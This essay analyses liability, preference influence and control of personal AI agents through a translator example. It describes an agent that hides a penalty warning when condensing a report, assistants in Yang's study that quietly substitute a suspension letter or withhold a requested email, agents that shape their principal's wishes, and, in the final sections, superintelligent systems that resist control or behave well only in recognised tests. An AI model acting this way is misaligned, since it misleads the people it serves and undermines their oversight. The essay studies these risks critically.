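Suppose the translator has told her agent to accept technical work at €0.12 a word or more whenever her calendar has room. A publisher offers her a 40,000-word manual for €4,800, due on 30 June. The agent sends the contract to a review service, which is an AI agent run by another company. The service returns a report with twelve points. The ninth says that, unusually, the translator must pay €500 for each day of delay, with no upper limit. Her agent condenses the report to "terms reviewed, no obstacles" and signs. In June she catches pneumonia, and she delivers the manual 21 days late. The publisher claims

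21 × €500 = €10,500,

which is more than twice her fee.

The publisher can claim this only if the contract binds her. Courts decide such questions about human agents under the law of agency. Desai and Riedl (2026) explain in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* that an agent has actual authority to do what the principal has asked and whatever the agent reasonably believes the principal has consented to. Their example is an assistant whose employer wants an urgent document delivered 250 miles away by nine the next morning and says nothing about cost. The assistant may probably choose a $150 courier even though another would charge $75. Similarly, the translator's agent probably had no actual authority to accept an unlimited penalty, since no reasonable assistant would think the translator had agreed to one.

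She may be bound anyway because of what she led the publisher to believe, which lawyers call apparent authority. She let the agent sign contracts from her own account, and the publisher had no reason to suspect a limit. Without such a rule, principals could keep their agents' good bargains and disown the bad ones, and people would be reluctant to deal with agents. A human agent who had exceeded his instructions would owe her for the loss, but software owns nothing, so the loss stays with her.

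Since software cannot consent to be a legal agent, a court might instead treat it as the translator's tool and its signature as hers. Companies have been held liable for their software in this way, as Air Canada was after its customer-service chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a fare. Under either approach, the translator probably owes the money unless a court reduces the penalty, as courts in many countries can when it is grossly disproportionate.

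She knew that her agent could sign contracts and that agents make mistakes, but she did not know about the clause. She could have prevented the loss more easily than anyone, by limiting penalties to a tenth of the fee or by reading twelve points. Her fault is real but small, and the size of the debt comes from the clause and the pneumonia. Worse, the law often treats a principal as knowing what her agent knows. A court might therefore find that she knew about the clause because two programs had processed a warning about it, though no human had read it. Kolt calls it unclear how to determine what an AI agent "knows" or "should know".

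Now suppose the provider's engineers had seen the agent drop warnings before when it condensed long reports. They knew nothing about this contract, but they could have made the agent pass on any clause that a reviewer marked as unusual, so they are the most plausible people to blame. However, Desai and Riedl expect the terms of service for AI agents to disclaim perfect operation, as those of other software do, so the provider may owe her nothing.

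Kolt would divide liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. That would make the provider liable for much of the €10,500. He prefers this to the rule that principals are liable for an agent's wrongs in proportion to their control over it, because under that rule companies could reduce their liability by controlling their agents less. He also warns that if specialised agents were held to a higher standard, as human experts are in law, large companies might stop selling agents made for translators' contracts and leave that business to smaller firms that would do it less safely.

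The publisher knew about its own clause and could have pointed it out. Whether it should have depends partly on whether it knew it was dealing with software. If a human agent conceals that he is acting for someone else, the law makes him a party to the contract, since the other side was relying on him. Here the publisher knew who the principal was but may not have known there was an agent, and it could reasonably have assumed that a person had read the clause. If the publisher's contracts are also written by an AI agent, and that agent adds such clauses because other agents accept them, then it may be that no person on either side knew what the contract said.

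Desai and Riedl think software could handle authority better than the law does, because the law relies largely on human agents' fear of liability. Online, an agent can usually act only through the other side's interface, which could require it to state whom it represents and what it may agree to. If the translator's agent had presented a €480 limit on penalties, the publisher's system could have refused the signature.

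The review service found the clause and reported it, so the company behind it owes the translator nothing. If it had missed the clause, she would have had a harder time holding anyone responsible. Human agents may normally appoint a sub-agent only if they reasonably believe that the principal consents, or in an emergency when they cannot reach her, and they are responsible to her for what the sub-agent does. The translator's software cannot be held responsible, so she would have to pursue a company whose name she might first learn from the log. Kolt asks whether sub-agents should report to the human principal as well as to the agent that appointed them. A copy of the review service's report would probably have saved the translator €10,500, though she would soon stop reading the copies if her agent hired fifty services a week.

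Every step in this case is on record and the law can make someone pay, but it is harder to say who is to blame. The translator did not read a report, some engineers tolerated a known fault and a publisher used a harsh clause, but nobody decided that she should risk twice her fee.

### More hands than the law expects

Cheong and colleagues object to the model used so far, which treats the translator as the principal and the software as her agent. Agency law handles large organisations and sub-agents by treating each link as a pair, in which one party directs the other. But an AI agent takes direction from several parties at once. Its provider not only gives it orders but also shapes how it reasons, through training. Outsiders can influence it too, by hiding instructions in documents it reads.

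Fault is hard to prove when an AI system causes harm. According to Cheong and colleagues, the same harmful output could come from careless testing, a risk that somebody knowingly took, or a restriction that developers imposed to prevent something worse. Without the provider's internal records, an outsider usually cannot tell which.

The objection matters more for the translator than for the publisher, which only needs to know who its contract is with. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the leading summary of American agency law, gives the principal a right of control. A comment that Desai and Riedl quote adds that this right presupposes that the principal can, throughout the relationship, assess the agent's performance, instruct the agent and end the relationship. The translator can end the relationship in a minute, and she can instruct her agent within whatever bounds the developer's hidden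 instructions allow. But she can assess only part of its work, and the hidden warning was not in that part. It seems unfair to give her all of a principal's obligations when she has only some of a principal's powers.

Cheong and colleagues suggest strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, for defined kinds of harm. They also suggest presumptions against a company that controls the relevant evidence. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive combines the two, but it compensates only for death, injury, damaged property and lost data. A bad contract causes none of these, so the translator could not claim under it.

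### What could replace a chain of command

Armies also divide control among engineers, testers and commanders. This can work because they all serve the same state, under a common hierarchy and body of law. A commander who cannot inspect a weapon's software depends on people who are supposed to share his goals. The translator's provider, by contrast, also serves shareholders and several million other customers, whose interests may differ from the translator's.

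Civilian institutions make it safe to rely on strangers such as brokers and surgeons. Cheong and colleagues point out that licensing exams, professional codes, malpractice cases and insurance have built up a shared idea of careful work, which lets courts judge whether a professional was careful. AI agents have no such standard. Benchmarks rank models, but they do not establish what a careful agent does when a contract includes an unlimited penalty. Certification could begin to fill that gap, for example by requiring any agent that signs contracts to show its principal every open-ended liability first.

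Legislators could also place duties on providers, as they have on other intermediaries. In the United States, the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 imposes duties of loyalty and disclosure on advisory firms. California licenses talent agents and forbids them to share fees with the employers they negotiate with. A similar rule could stop a provider from taking commissions from the publishers whose offers its agents assess.

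Insurance would cover losses for which nobody is at fault, as it already does for other accidents. If the translator had been insured, she would have got most of her €10,500 back. Insurers might also make agents safer by refusing to cover any agent that can accept unlimited penalties.

All of these put somebody in control, but often not the principal. A certifier decides what agents must do, an insurer decides what its customers may delegate, and a provider that has to pay for its agents' mistakes will limit what they can do. Such a provider might block contracts with very small presses because their terms are irregular and the sums are hardly worth the risk. This would protect the translator from penalty clauses, but it would also prevent her from using her agent to accept the novel she has always wanted to translate.

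Other duties would strengthen the user's own position. A provider could be required to pass on warnings from sub-agents, give her the complete log, and let her move her instructions and records to a competitor. Komaitis and Chowdhury similarly want users to be able to withdraw an agent's authority and avoid being locked into one platform. These duties would not compensate her for a bad contract, so she would need both kinds of duty.

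### Answering for a more capable agent

Records of an agent's actions can be accurate even if nobody understands the agent. A bank's list of payments is equally accurate however capable the agent that made them, provided the agent cannot edit the list. As agents become more capable, the records grow longer and more entries come from sub-agents, but an investigator can still follow them.

People can still be held liable too, if liability does not depend on what they could foresee. Agency law limits a principal's liability for negligence to foreseeable harm, and Kolt doubts that this limit suits agents whose behaviour is so hard to predict. If legislators keep the limit, more victims will go uncompensated as agents do more surprising things, but if they drop it, people will pay for acts they could not have expected. An agent that runs a business in two countries can also build up debts far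 beyond what a translator owns, so the rule would need to be backed by compulsory insurance or a provider's guarantee.

Blame depends on knowledge, and a principal knows less about each decision her agent makes as the capability gap between them widens. She might still deserve blame for delegating to something she did not understand, but that is harder to argue as agents improve. Suppose she would accept a ruinous clause in one in 50 contracts if she read them herself, and her agent accepts one in 500. Delegating is then the careful choice, and when the agent accepts such a clause, neither she nor the provider need have done anything wrong. As agents improve, a larger share of their remaining mistakes will be ones for which nobody deserves blame.

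For contracts this may be acceptable. People already live with accidents that are nobody's fault, and a publisher cares more about being paid than about having someone to resent. Other acts are harder to treat as accidents. Suppose the agent passes a small client's confidential draft to a larger client because it calculates that the favour will bring in more work. A human assistant who did this would have decided to betray the client, and could be asked why. The translator could compensate the client, show him the log and apologise, but she would have to rely on the agent's account of why it shared the draft.

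## When the agent influences what its principal wants

Limits, checks, stop buttons and liability rules all protect what the principal wants, and they rest on the assumption that the agent doesn't influence what that is. Targeting rules can rest on the same assumption about commanders, because software that recommends targets may change a commander's mind about which vehicle to strike, but he is still trying to take the same bridge. A personal agent advises its principal, filters her mail, ranks her options and reminds her of some things and not others. Over months, these influences can change her aims.

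### Tracking in a circle

Suppose that in January the translator wants fiction to make up 40% of her work. Her agent ranks offers partly by fee, so the share of fiction it shows her is always a fifth smaller than the share she currently wants. Nobody intended this. Suppose also that each month her wish moves halfway towards what she sees, because the offers in front of her shape her idea of what work exists and what she is good at. In the first month she sees 32% and comes to want 36%. After *n* months she wants

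40% × 0.9ⁿ,

which is about 11% after a year.

The agent met the tracking condition throughout those months, since it would have shown her more fiction if she had wanted more. The gap between what she wanted and what she saw shrank from eight percentage points to a little over two, so an auditor who measured how well the agent matched her wishes would record an improvement. The condition rules out an agent that refuses to show her novels she wants, but not one that gradually stops her wanting them.

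The numbers are invented, and real people's wishes may be much harder to change. But any agent that both follows its principal's wishes and influences them can produce this circle, so meeting the tracking condition does not show whether she controls the agent or the agent controls what she wants.

An agent can also keep its principal's wishes from changing. *What Makes Creation Human?* (Cao, 2026), a paper on authorship and generative AI, describes a "preference-locking loop". The system predicts what a user will like from what she liked before and offers more of the same. She accepts it, and her acceptance becomes evidence for the next prediction. If the translator has taken patent work for three years, an excellent predictor will offer her more patents, and she may never learn whether she would have enjoyed translating a cookbook.

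### Whose wishes they are

Guidance control, the theory behind the tracking condition, can help here because it also requires the mechanism behind a person's act to be her own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven contrast modern theories of this kind with those of older compatibilists such as Hobbes and Hume, who thought an act was free if it came from the person's desires and not from outside force. On that older view, a translator who sincerely wants patents is free, whatever made her want them.

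The philosopher Alfred Mele published a well-known thought experiment in 1995. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day and loves it. Her colleague Beth is equally talented, but after years of careful thought she has decided that other things matter more. Their dean wants more output, so he hires brainwashers, who erase Beth's values overnight and install Ann's. Beth wakes up eager to work. When she reflects on her new values, she endorses them, just as Ann endorses hers.

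Mele concluded that Ann governs her own life and Beth doesn't. Since the two women now have the same values and reflect on them in the same way, the difference must lie in their histories. Harry Frankfurt disagreed. He thought what counts is whether a person identifies with her motives now. Even if a manipulator has given her a whole new character, he argued, she is responsible for what she does with it, because circumstances that nobody chose have shaped everyone else's character too.

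Derk Pereboom pressed that last point against both sides. He imagined four murderers. Neuroscientists directly control the thoughts of the first and programmed the second at birth. A strict community trained the third, and the fourth's character came from ordinary causes in a deterministic world. Pereboom found no difference between one case and the next that would make one man responsible and the other not, so he concluded that none of them is responsible. Anyone who thinks that Beth's history disqualifies her has to explain why an ordinary upbringing does not disqualify everybody.

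Those who think history matters also disagree about what it has to contain. Suppose a freak accident assembles an adult out of loose atoms, with a mind exactly like Ann's. Fischer and Ravizza, who devised guidance control, require a person to have taken responsibility for her way of deciding. That takes time, so the new woman does not yet own her values. Mele requires only that nobody has bypassed her capacity to think about her values, and she meets that condition. Mele's version is easier to apply to a personal agent, because the translator might find out that one of her wishes was formed in the wrong way, but she could hardly prove that all of them were formed in the right way.

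The theory lost much of this when it was extended from people to machines. In Fischer and Ravizza's account, ownership concerns how a person acquired her way of making decisions. The counterpart for machines is the tracing condition, which an engineer could satisfy by knowing that the ranking favours high fees and being ready to answer for it. The translator's agent could then meet both conditions for meaningful human control while it talked her out of fiction.

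### A condition with a history in it

One way to repair the tracking condition is to require that the agent track reasons the principal would still endorse if she learned how she came to have them. In the example, the translator would learn that for a year her agent had shown her less fiction than she wanted because of how it ranked fees. If she was glad to be rid of a romantic idea, the agent would meet the condition. If she felt cheated, the agent would fail it, even though it had acted on her wishes every day.

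In 1991 John Christman proposed a similar test for desires, under which a desire is a person's own if she did not resist the way it developed, or would not have resisted had she paid attention. He added that whatever influenced the desire must not have damaged her ability to reflect on it. The repaired condition needs a similar addition, because Beth passes without it. She would probably thank the dean if somebody told her about the brainwashers. The principal therefore has to judge by standards that did not come from the same influence.

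Ordinary advice passes easily. An accountant tells the translator that literary fees would leave her unable to pay her rent, and she gives up the idea of a novel. When she asks herself why she gave it up, she remembers a true statement about money. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) draws the line here, between persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation, which deceives them to avoid that scrutiny.

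Friendship is a harder case, because friends mostly change each other without argument. The translator might start reading Portuguese poetry because a friend loves it and she likes his company. He has not given her a reason in Simon's sense, but she would hardly mind learning how she acquired the taste. She would mind if a publisher had been paying him to bring up the poems. The repaired condition handles both versions correctly. It is also stricter than a ban on false statements, since everything the paid friend said about the poems may have been true.

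This matters for agents because reminders, rankings and silences are not arguments either. Companies also have a motive to pay for them. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) notes that companies have a growing economic incentive to embed commercial influence in people's conversations with AI. If the translator learned that her agent's developer earned a commission on patent work, she might reject a preference she would have kept if the ranking had been an honest mistake.

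Education is the hardest case. A child cannot agree in advance to become someone who cares about grammar, and the adult who approves of her schooling judges it by standards that the school taught her. Applied strictly, the addition that excludes Beth's endorsement would also exclude the adult's. The best reply is probably that good schooling leaves people able to reject it. Some pupils come to hate grammar, and many adults think their teachers were wrong about something, while the brainwashers left Beth no way to reject what they did. But this is a difference of degree, and some schools are closer to the dean than to the accountant. The repaired condition is therefore clearest about particular wishes that form over months, and weakest about an influence that starts in childhood and affects everything.

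It also leaves the principal's endorsement hypothetical. Cao proposes a more active version for creative work, in which a person's reasons may form and change as she works with the system. She must be able to evaluate those changes and turn the work in a direction the system did not offer, and the changes must affect what happens next. Rejecting one output isn't enough if the system's bias stays in place. For the translator, declining one patent would have to change what her agent brings her next week.

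Some of the translator's reasons may never reach her agent. Cao reports that Pozzi and Santoni de Sio argued in 2026 that formal participation does not amount to meaningful human control if a system admits only the preferences its model can recognise and systematically excludes people's other experiences and values. Suppose the agent has settings for fee, deadline and subject. She participates by adjusting them every week, but she cannot use them to say that she would like to translate something her mother could read. After a few years, she may describe her own ambitions in those terms.

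The argument is strongest against systems with fixed menus. An agent built on a language model can take a sentence about her mother as an instruction, but the sentence may not change which offers the agent shows her. She would have to compare the offers before and after to find out.

### What the persuasion experiments measured

Most of the evidence on whether AI systems change people's minds concerns politics. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison with skilled humans, reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the three on opinions, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI model that was trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change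 among people who had chatted about something neutral.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours. In the fourth experiment, the AI raised donations to a charity by 21.3 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with 6.6 pence for canvassers who had spent their careers fundraising.

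The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote and how quickly. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, whereas debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it no longer outperformed debaters who had practised against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted the conversation's effect better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell when a partner was making things up. If a principal finds her agent's long, detailed messages convincing, that is therefore little evidence that they are right.

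An experiment closer to daily life found a much smaller effect. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

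Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force anyone to sit through an argument. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence that the laboratory effects carry over to the real world, and Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, thinks these effects probably do not carry over.

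This is reassuring about elections, but a personal agent has more opportunities to influence its principal than a campaign's chatbot has to influence a voter. The covert chatbot could only try to persuade people when its topic came up. The translator's agent sorts her offers every morning, and it doesn't need to argue to influence what she wants. Linch counts preference shaping, capturing attention and building relationships as forms of persuasion, and we learn little about these from experiments that measure opinion before and after an argument.

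### How influence adds up

The effects of a single conversation fade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study that Hackenburg also led, found that 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained after a month. In the later study, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

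A personal agent, however, can repeat itself. Suppose that each nudge moves a wish by one point and that 40% of its effect survives a month. If nudges simply add up and fade at a constant rate, one nudge a month levels off at

1 ÷ (1 − 0.4) ≈ 1.7 points.

With one nudge a day, about 97% of the effect remains when the next one comes, and the total levels off at about 33 points. Nobody knows whether influence accumulates like this. Hackenburg and colleagues leave repeated conversations to future research. The 1-point result after eight weeks is evidence against strong accumulation, at least for a topic that comes up only occasionally. People may also tire of a message or start to resist it.

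Wishes about work also differ from opinions because acting on them can change a person's options. Someone who changes her mind about a tax for a month and then changes it back has lost nothing, but if the translator turns down novels for two years, the small presses stop writing to her and her sample chapter gets old. By then she may be right to prefer patents to fiction, though the agent helped create the circumstances that make patents the better choice.

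Trust may also strengthen an agent's influence over time. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, a 2026 series of experiments, people worked with an assistant that eventually argued for a wrong answer. Among those who had talked with it and received feedback on earlier answers, 67% accepted the wrong answer from an assistant with a helpful record, compared with 21% from an unhelpful one. Without feedback, the record made no difference. The translator gets feedback whenever a flight leaves on time or an invoice is correct. Her agent earns her trust on matters she can check, and she may extend that trust to questions on which she gets no feedback, such as which work suits her.

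### When the principal changes direction

An agent with a long memory may also resist a change that started with its principal. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, studied what happens when people reverse a decision they made with an assistant's help. In the main experiment, 360 people managed an imaginary $10,000 investment in a start-up and used an assistant, whose replies Yang had scripted, to write a letter urging others to invest. Then the lead investor pulled out most of his money. All the participants chose to withdraw completely and told the assistant to write a cancellation letter.

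For 60 participants, the assistant wrote the letter as instructed, and 53 of them sent it. For another 60, it wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, without telling them about the change. Although these participants could have asked for corrections, 45 (75%) sent the suspension letter and only seven sent a cancellation. When asked whether the assistant had tried to change their minds, they gave it an average of 2.4 out of 7, about the same as the 2.6 it received from participants whose instruction it had followed.

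When the assistant openly questioned the decision instead, more people noticed the pressure, and only 47% to 60% sent a letter, depending on how the assistant objected. But every letter they sent was a real cancellation. Open resistance took up people's time and sometimes stopped them from acting, while the quiet substitution completed the task but carried out a different decision.

An agent that substitutes a letter plainly fails the tracking condition, but its principal's wishes may then change to match what it did. Of the 45 people who sent the suspension letter, 34 afterwards said they wanted suspension, so by then the letter matched their stated wishes. Part of this shift would have happened anyway, since 43% of the people whose assistant obeyed also ended up preferring suspension. The figure was 70% in the substitution group, and the assistant's letter probably caused the difference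 of about 27 percentage points. Yang measured these wishes only after people had acted, so some participants may have noticed the change and liked it.

To see whether real models behave this way, Yang had six of them spend ten rounds of conversation discussing an executive's decision to remove an employee, then asked for a letter reversing the executive's position. Without the conversation, the five models tested wrote all 130 letters. After the conversation, GPT-5.5 wrote all 45, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote four of 45 and usually asked the user to explain or reconsider first. Of the 197 letters that the six models did write, 71 contained changes nobody had asked for, mostly apologies and conciliatory phrases.

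In another scenario, a founder talked himself out of taking his company public and asked for an email telling the board that it would stay private. Nine of 90 responses wrote the email as asked. Thirty-six announced a pause or a delay instead, and the rest withheld the email. The conversations were deliberately extreme, the user gave no reason for reversing the personnel decision, and newer models may behave differently. Still, the results show that a model can override what a person wants now because of what they wanted before.

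Yang recommends that an agent follow the current instruction, though it may use the history to check whether a change is intentional. If the agent departs from the instruction, Yang says it should disclose this outside the document itself. When the assistant asked permission to give its view, only 61% of participants went on to send a letter, so Yang would reserve such questions for high-stakes decisions.

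### Years with one agent

The longest of these experiments lasted eight weeks, and the follow-ups measured the remaining effects of conversations that had ended months earlier. None observed people living with one agent that remembered them, sorted their options and acted for them. The experiments also measured views on matters that researchers can describe in a sentence, such as a tax or a charity, and compared them with the views of people who had not received the same persuasion. The translator cannot be compared with someone who had the same clients but no agent, so nobody can say what she would have wanted by now without one.

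Longer studies could help, for instance by randomly assigning people to agents that rank options differently and asking them each year what they want from their work. Somebody would still have to decide which changes were bad. Most people want something different after five years, and wanting exactly the same things might itself be a sign of a problem.

In the meantime she can collect some of the evidence the repaired condition requires. Each January she could write down what work she hopes for and why, in a notebook the agent cannot read or edit. Four times a year she could read a month of unfiltered enquiries and compare them with what the agent showed her. If her wishes had changed and the agent's list had leaned in the same direction, she would have reason to suspect the agent, though not proof. She could then ask for a list without that lean for a few months and see whether her old wishes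 returned.

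## Whether a person can control an agent far more capable than they are

A notebook and a list of unfiltered enquiries help the translator only while she can understand them and change her agent's behaviour. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, argues that nobody will be able to do either with superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms the best human minds across a wide range of tasks. *Control Inversion* (Aguirre, 2025) is named for his prediction that AI systems, unlike tools that give power to their users, will absorb more and more of it as they become more intelligent, general and above all autonomous.

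### Aguirre's case for impossibility

Aguirre defines meaningful human control by five properties. The examples here apply them to the translator.

| Property | Example |
|---|---|
| Comprehensibility | She can understand what her agent is doing and why |
| Goal modification | She can replace "earn more" with "translate more fiction" |
| Behavioural boundaries | The agent keeps to the sums, suppliers and types of action she allows |
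| Decision override | She can refuse a contract that it wants to sign |
| Emergency shutdown | She can stop it altogether |

Most of this overlaps with the criteria from the weapons debate. The power to change goals matters more for a personal agent than for a missile, because a person may change her mind several times while the agent serves her. The list does not include responsibility, so a person could be legally liable for everything a superintelligent agent did even if she had none of these powers over it.

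Aguirre argues in three ways that people cannot have such control over a superintelligence.

- Conflict: people who control a system stop it from doing things it might otherwise do, so control is inherently adversarial. A superintelligence would be faster, more strategic and more capable than the people restraining it. The weaker side eventually loses such a contest, whatever restraints it started with.
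- Speed and depth: even if the system wanted exactly what people want, it would think so much faster, and about such complex matters, that their decisions would come too late or rest on no real understanding. Control would be either impossible or meaningless.
- Circumstances: AI companies are racing each other, delegation saves money, and autonomous systems might spread beyond anyone's reach. These pressures undermine control measures, including ones that would otherwise work.

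Aguirre imagines a chief executive who lives through one hour for every fifty that pass at her rapidly growing company. During one of her eight-hour days, each employee works 400 hours, or ten ordinary weeks. If she takes five minutes to consider a request, the employee who made it waits more than four hours. Even if her staff were perfectly loyal, she would mostly be approving things that had already happened. The translator is better off for now, because her agent has to wait for publishers who answer at human speed, but she will lose that protection as publishers start to use agents too.

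The one exception Aguirre allows is that developers might, in theory, be able to build a controlled superintelligence using formally verified systems, whose properties are proved mathematically, if they took extreme care and expanded capability gradually. He thinks this would require a near-complete reversal of current priorities.

### Limiting something more intelligent

Some philosophers try to make it true by definition that humans cannot control a superintelligence. Rudnick (2019), in *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem*, starts from the definition of a superintelligence as more intelligent than every human. If humans controlled it, at least one of them could limit what it does. Rudnick holds that anyone who can do this must be at least as intelligent as the system, which contradicts the definition.

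Rudnick acknowledges that less intelligent things often limit more intelligent ones. The fungus *Ophiocordyceps*, for example, makes an infected ant bite down on a leaf high in a tree, apparently by acting on the ant's muscles and not its brain. The fungus then grows out of the ant's body and infects more ants. Rudnick replies that the premise covers only superintelligences, so ants do not refute it. But the premise then needs its own support, because a locked door can stop a burglar without being intelligent.

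A better reason for doubt comes from control theory. In its simplest form, W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety states that a controller with *R* possible responses to *D* different disturbances cannot reduce the number of possible results below *D* ÷ *R*. If the agent can put the translator in 1,000 kinds of situation and she can only approve or refuse, at least 500 kinds of result remain possible. However, the law assumes that the same response to different situations leads to different results, which is not true of a hard limit. If a bank refuses every payment above €500, the payment fails however ingenious the reason for it. Such a limit can hold against a much more capable agent, unless the agent finds another way to the same end.

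Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) focuses on those other ways. It equates AI safety with perfect security for all software and devices, which nobody can achieve, and concludes that less intelligent agents cannot permanently control more intelligent ones. Banks manage without perfect security because they can absorb most losses and repair most damage. The translator can do the same as long as her agent can't do anything irreparable. With a superintelligence, this would not be enough if a single failure could be irreversible.

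### Agents that accept correction

The argument from conflict assumes that the agent would defend aims of its own. A thermostat does not resist being adjusted, and an agent that met Carey and Everitt's conditions for accepting shutdown would not use its superior strategic ability against the person correcting it. Control therefore need not be adversarial, at least if developers can build such an agent.

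It is hard for a person to know whether they control an agent far more capable than they are. Suppose a translator has told her agent to stop 1,000 times and it has always obeyed. If those occasions are a fair sample, she can be 95% confident that it disobeys less than about 0.3% of the time. But an agent that would resist only when it was sure to succeed would have the same record if it had never had such a chance. Testing for this would mean giving the agent a real chance to escape control, which is dangerous, or a fake one, which it might recognise.

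Developers currently combine several incomplete kinds of evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concludes that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment is "very unlikely" in the company's models. It bases this on experience with earlier models, work with deliberately adversarial training processes, a review of how the company trained these models, and an assessment of their alignment. Each line of evidence alone makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they justify more confidence, provided that they would not all fail for the same reason. A model that recognised tests and behaved well in them could make more than one of these lines of evidence misleading, and the report acknowledges that models may recognise evaluations more often than Anthropic believes.

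A proof that an agent will obey would be better than a sample of its behaviour. Rice's theorem, from 1953, rules out any general method for deciding whether an arbitrary program has a given behaviour, but engineers can write particular programs so that they can prove how those programs will behave. Aguirre's exception for verified systems depends on this. Engineers don't write a language model's billions of weights, which come from training, so for now they can prove things about the software around an agent more easily than they can prove that the agent will obey.

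Some researchers instead plan for an agent that does resist. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes protocols meant to work even if a model intentionally subverts them, and reports that developers are applying such techniques to running agents. Researchers have also outlined how a company could argue that these techniques make a possibly misaligned system safe to deploy, but nobody has yet demonstrated such a case. This approach still treats control as a contest, as Aguirre describes it, and the contest gets harder as the agent becomes more capable.

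### Relying on lawyers

The translator cannot follow all her lawyer's reasoning about an indemnity clause, but she does not feel that he is running her life. Yet the argument from speed and depth, as it stands, would seem to imply that nobody can control a lawyer.

One reason is that his advantage is limited. He knows far more about contracts than she does, but he thinks at about her speed and knows less about translation and what she wants. He can usually reduce the problem to a choice she understands, such as accepting a lower fee or a greater risk. An agent far better than her at everything would also be better at predicting how she would react to each way of presenting the choice.

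She can also ask another lawyer. If two lawyers are each wrong in 5% of cases, and their mistakes are independent, both are wrong in only 0.25% of cases. But if half of each lawyer's mistakes come from a shared source, such as the same faulty textbook, both are wrong in about 2.6% of cases, about ten times as many. Agents built on the same few models or trained on similar data are more like the second pair. The translator can buy a second opinion from another provider's agent, but it may be much less useful than it appears.

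A lawyer who breaks a promise can lose his licence, his reputation and his savings. Rudnick cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett's argument that an AI system has no comparable reason to keep a promise, because it could copy itself to many places, so nobody could imprison or kill it. Courts can punish the provider instead, which gives the provider a reason to keep its agents honest. But that helps only if the provider can control them, and its managers would face the same problem as the slow chief executive.

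It can be reasonable to rely on an expert without understanding the work or being able to stop it. A patient under anaesthetic does so for hours, and is safe enough because other surgeons trained the one operating, wrote the rules she follows and can review what she did. The analogy with experts therefore works well for an agent that is far better than the translator but no better than the best human lawyers and negotiators, who could check it. It gives little support for relying on an agent that is better than everybody.

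### Control or good service

Another reply is that a person can control an agent without understanding its reasoning. The tracking condition requires only that the agent respond to the relevant reasons, and the tracing condition requires only that someone understand what the agent can do and the possible effects of using it. An agent could draw on ten thousand contracts to reach a decision by reasoning nobody could follow, and still respond faithfully to what the translator cares about.

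But a good hotel also responds to what its guests care about. The staff give a guest a quiet room because she likes quiet, and would have given her one above the bar if she had preferred that. Their service tracks her reasons, but she does not control the hotel. If she insists on a room that the manager is sure she will hate, he may find a polite way to put her somewhere else. For a principal to have control, her decision must prevail in such cases, even when the agent is right about what would suit her. She also lacks control if the agent has shaped her wishes, as the translator's agent did when it led her away from fiction.

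Participants in an online discussion, *Is "Control" of a Superintelligence Possible?*, disagree about whether a person's decisions could be real. One view is that control would be an illusion, because a system that predicted and influenced people well enough would in effect have settled their choices beforehand. In reply, a participant describes an AI that could manipulate people but does not want to. It listens to a person's wish, perhaps asks whether she is sure, and carries it out as she meant it. Another participant thinks the answer depends on how much slack the system has in its preferences, meaning how willing it is to accept outcomes it considers less than the best. With no slack, it would arrange for someone to sip her water three seconds earlier because that was very slightly better. With more slack, it would leave most outcomes to her even though it could predict what she would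 choose.

The idea of slack suggests a practical test. The translator can occasionally overrule her agent on something small, such as which of two dictionaries to renew, and see whether it abides by her choice. As with the shutdown record, this can show that an agent defers when little is at stake, but not that it would when the stakes are high.

People mostly give up direct control willingly because, as in Di Nucci's control paradox, the task then gets done more reliably. The translator's agent sends her invoices on time, as she wanted, but she no longer decides when each one goes out. This works well for her as long as she can take the task back. If she has forgotten how to invoice, or only the agent can find the records, she depends on the agent to keep sending them. Aguirre's prediction is the same paradox on a larger scale, since he expects that anyone who built a superintelligence to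 gain power would not keep it for long.

*Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) proposes that people keep authority regardless of the capability gap. A choice can still belong to the engineers even if an agent predicts its results more accurately than they do. As agents improve, the limits of human authority should stay the same, while exercising it should take less effort. People would stop reviewing every change to a program and instead review the decisions and contracts that software checks the changes against, because these are short, stable and far fewer.

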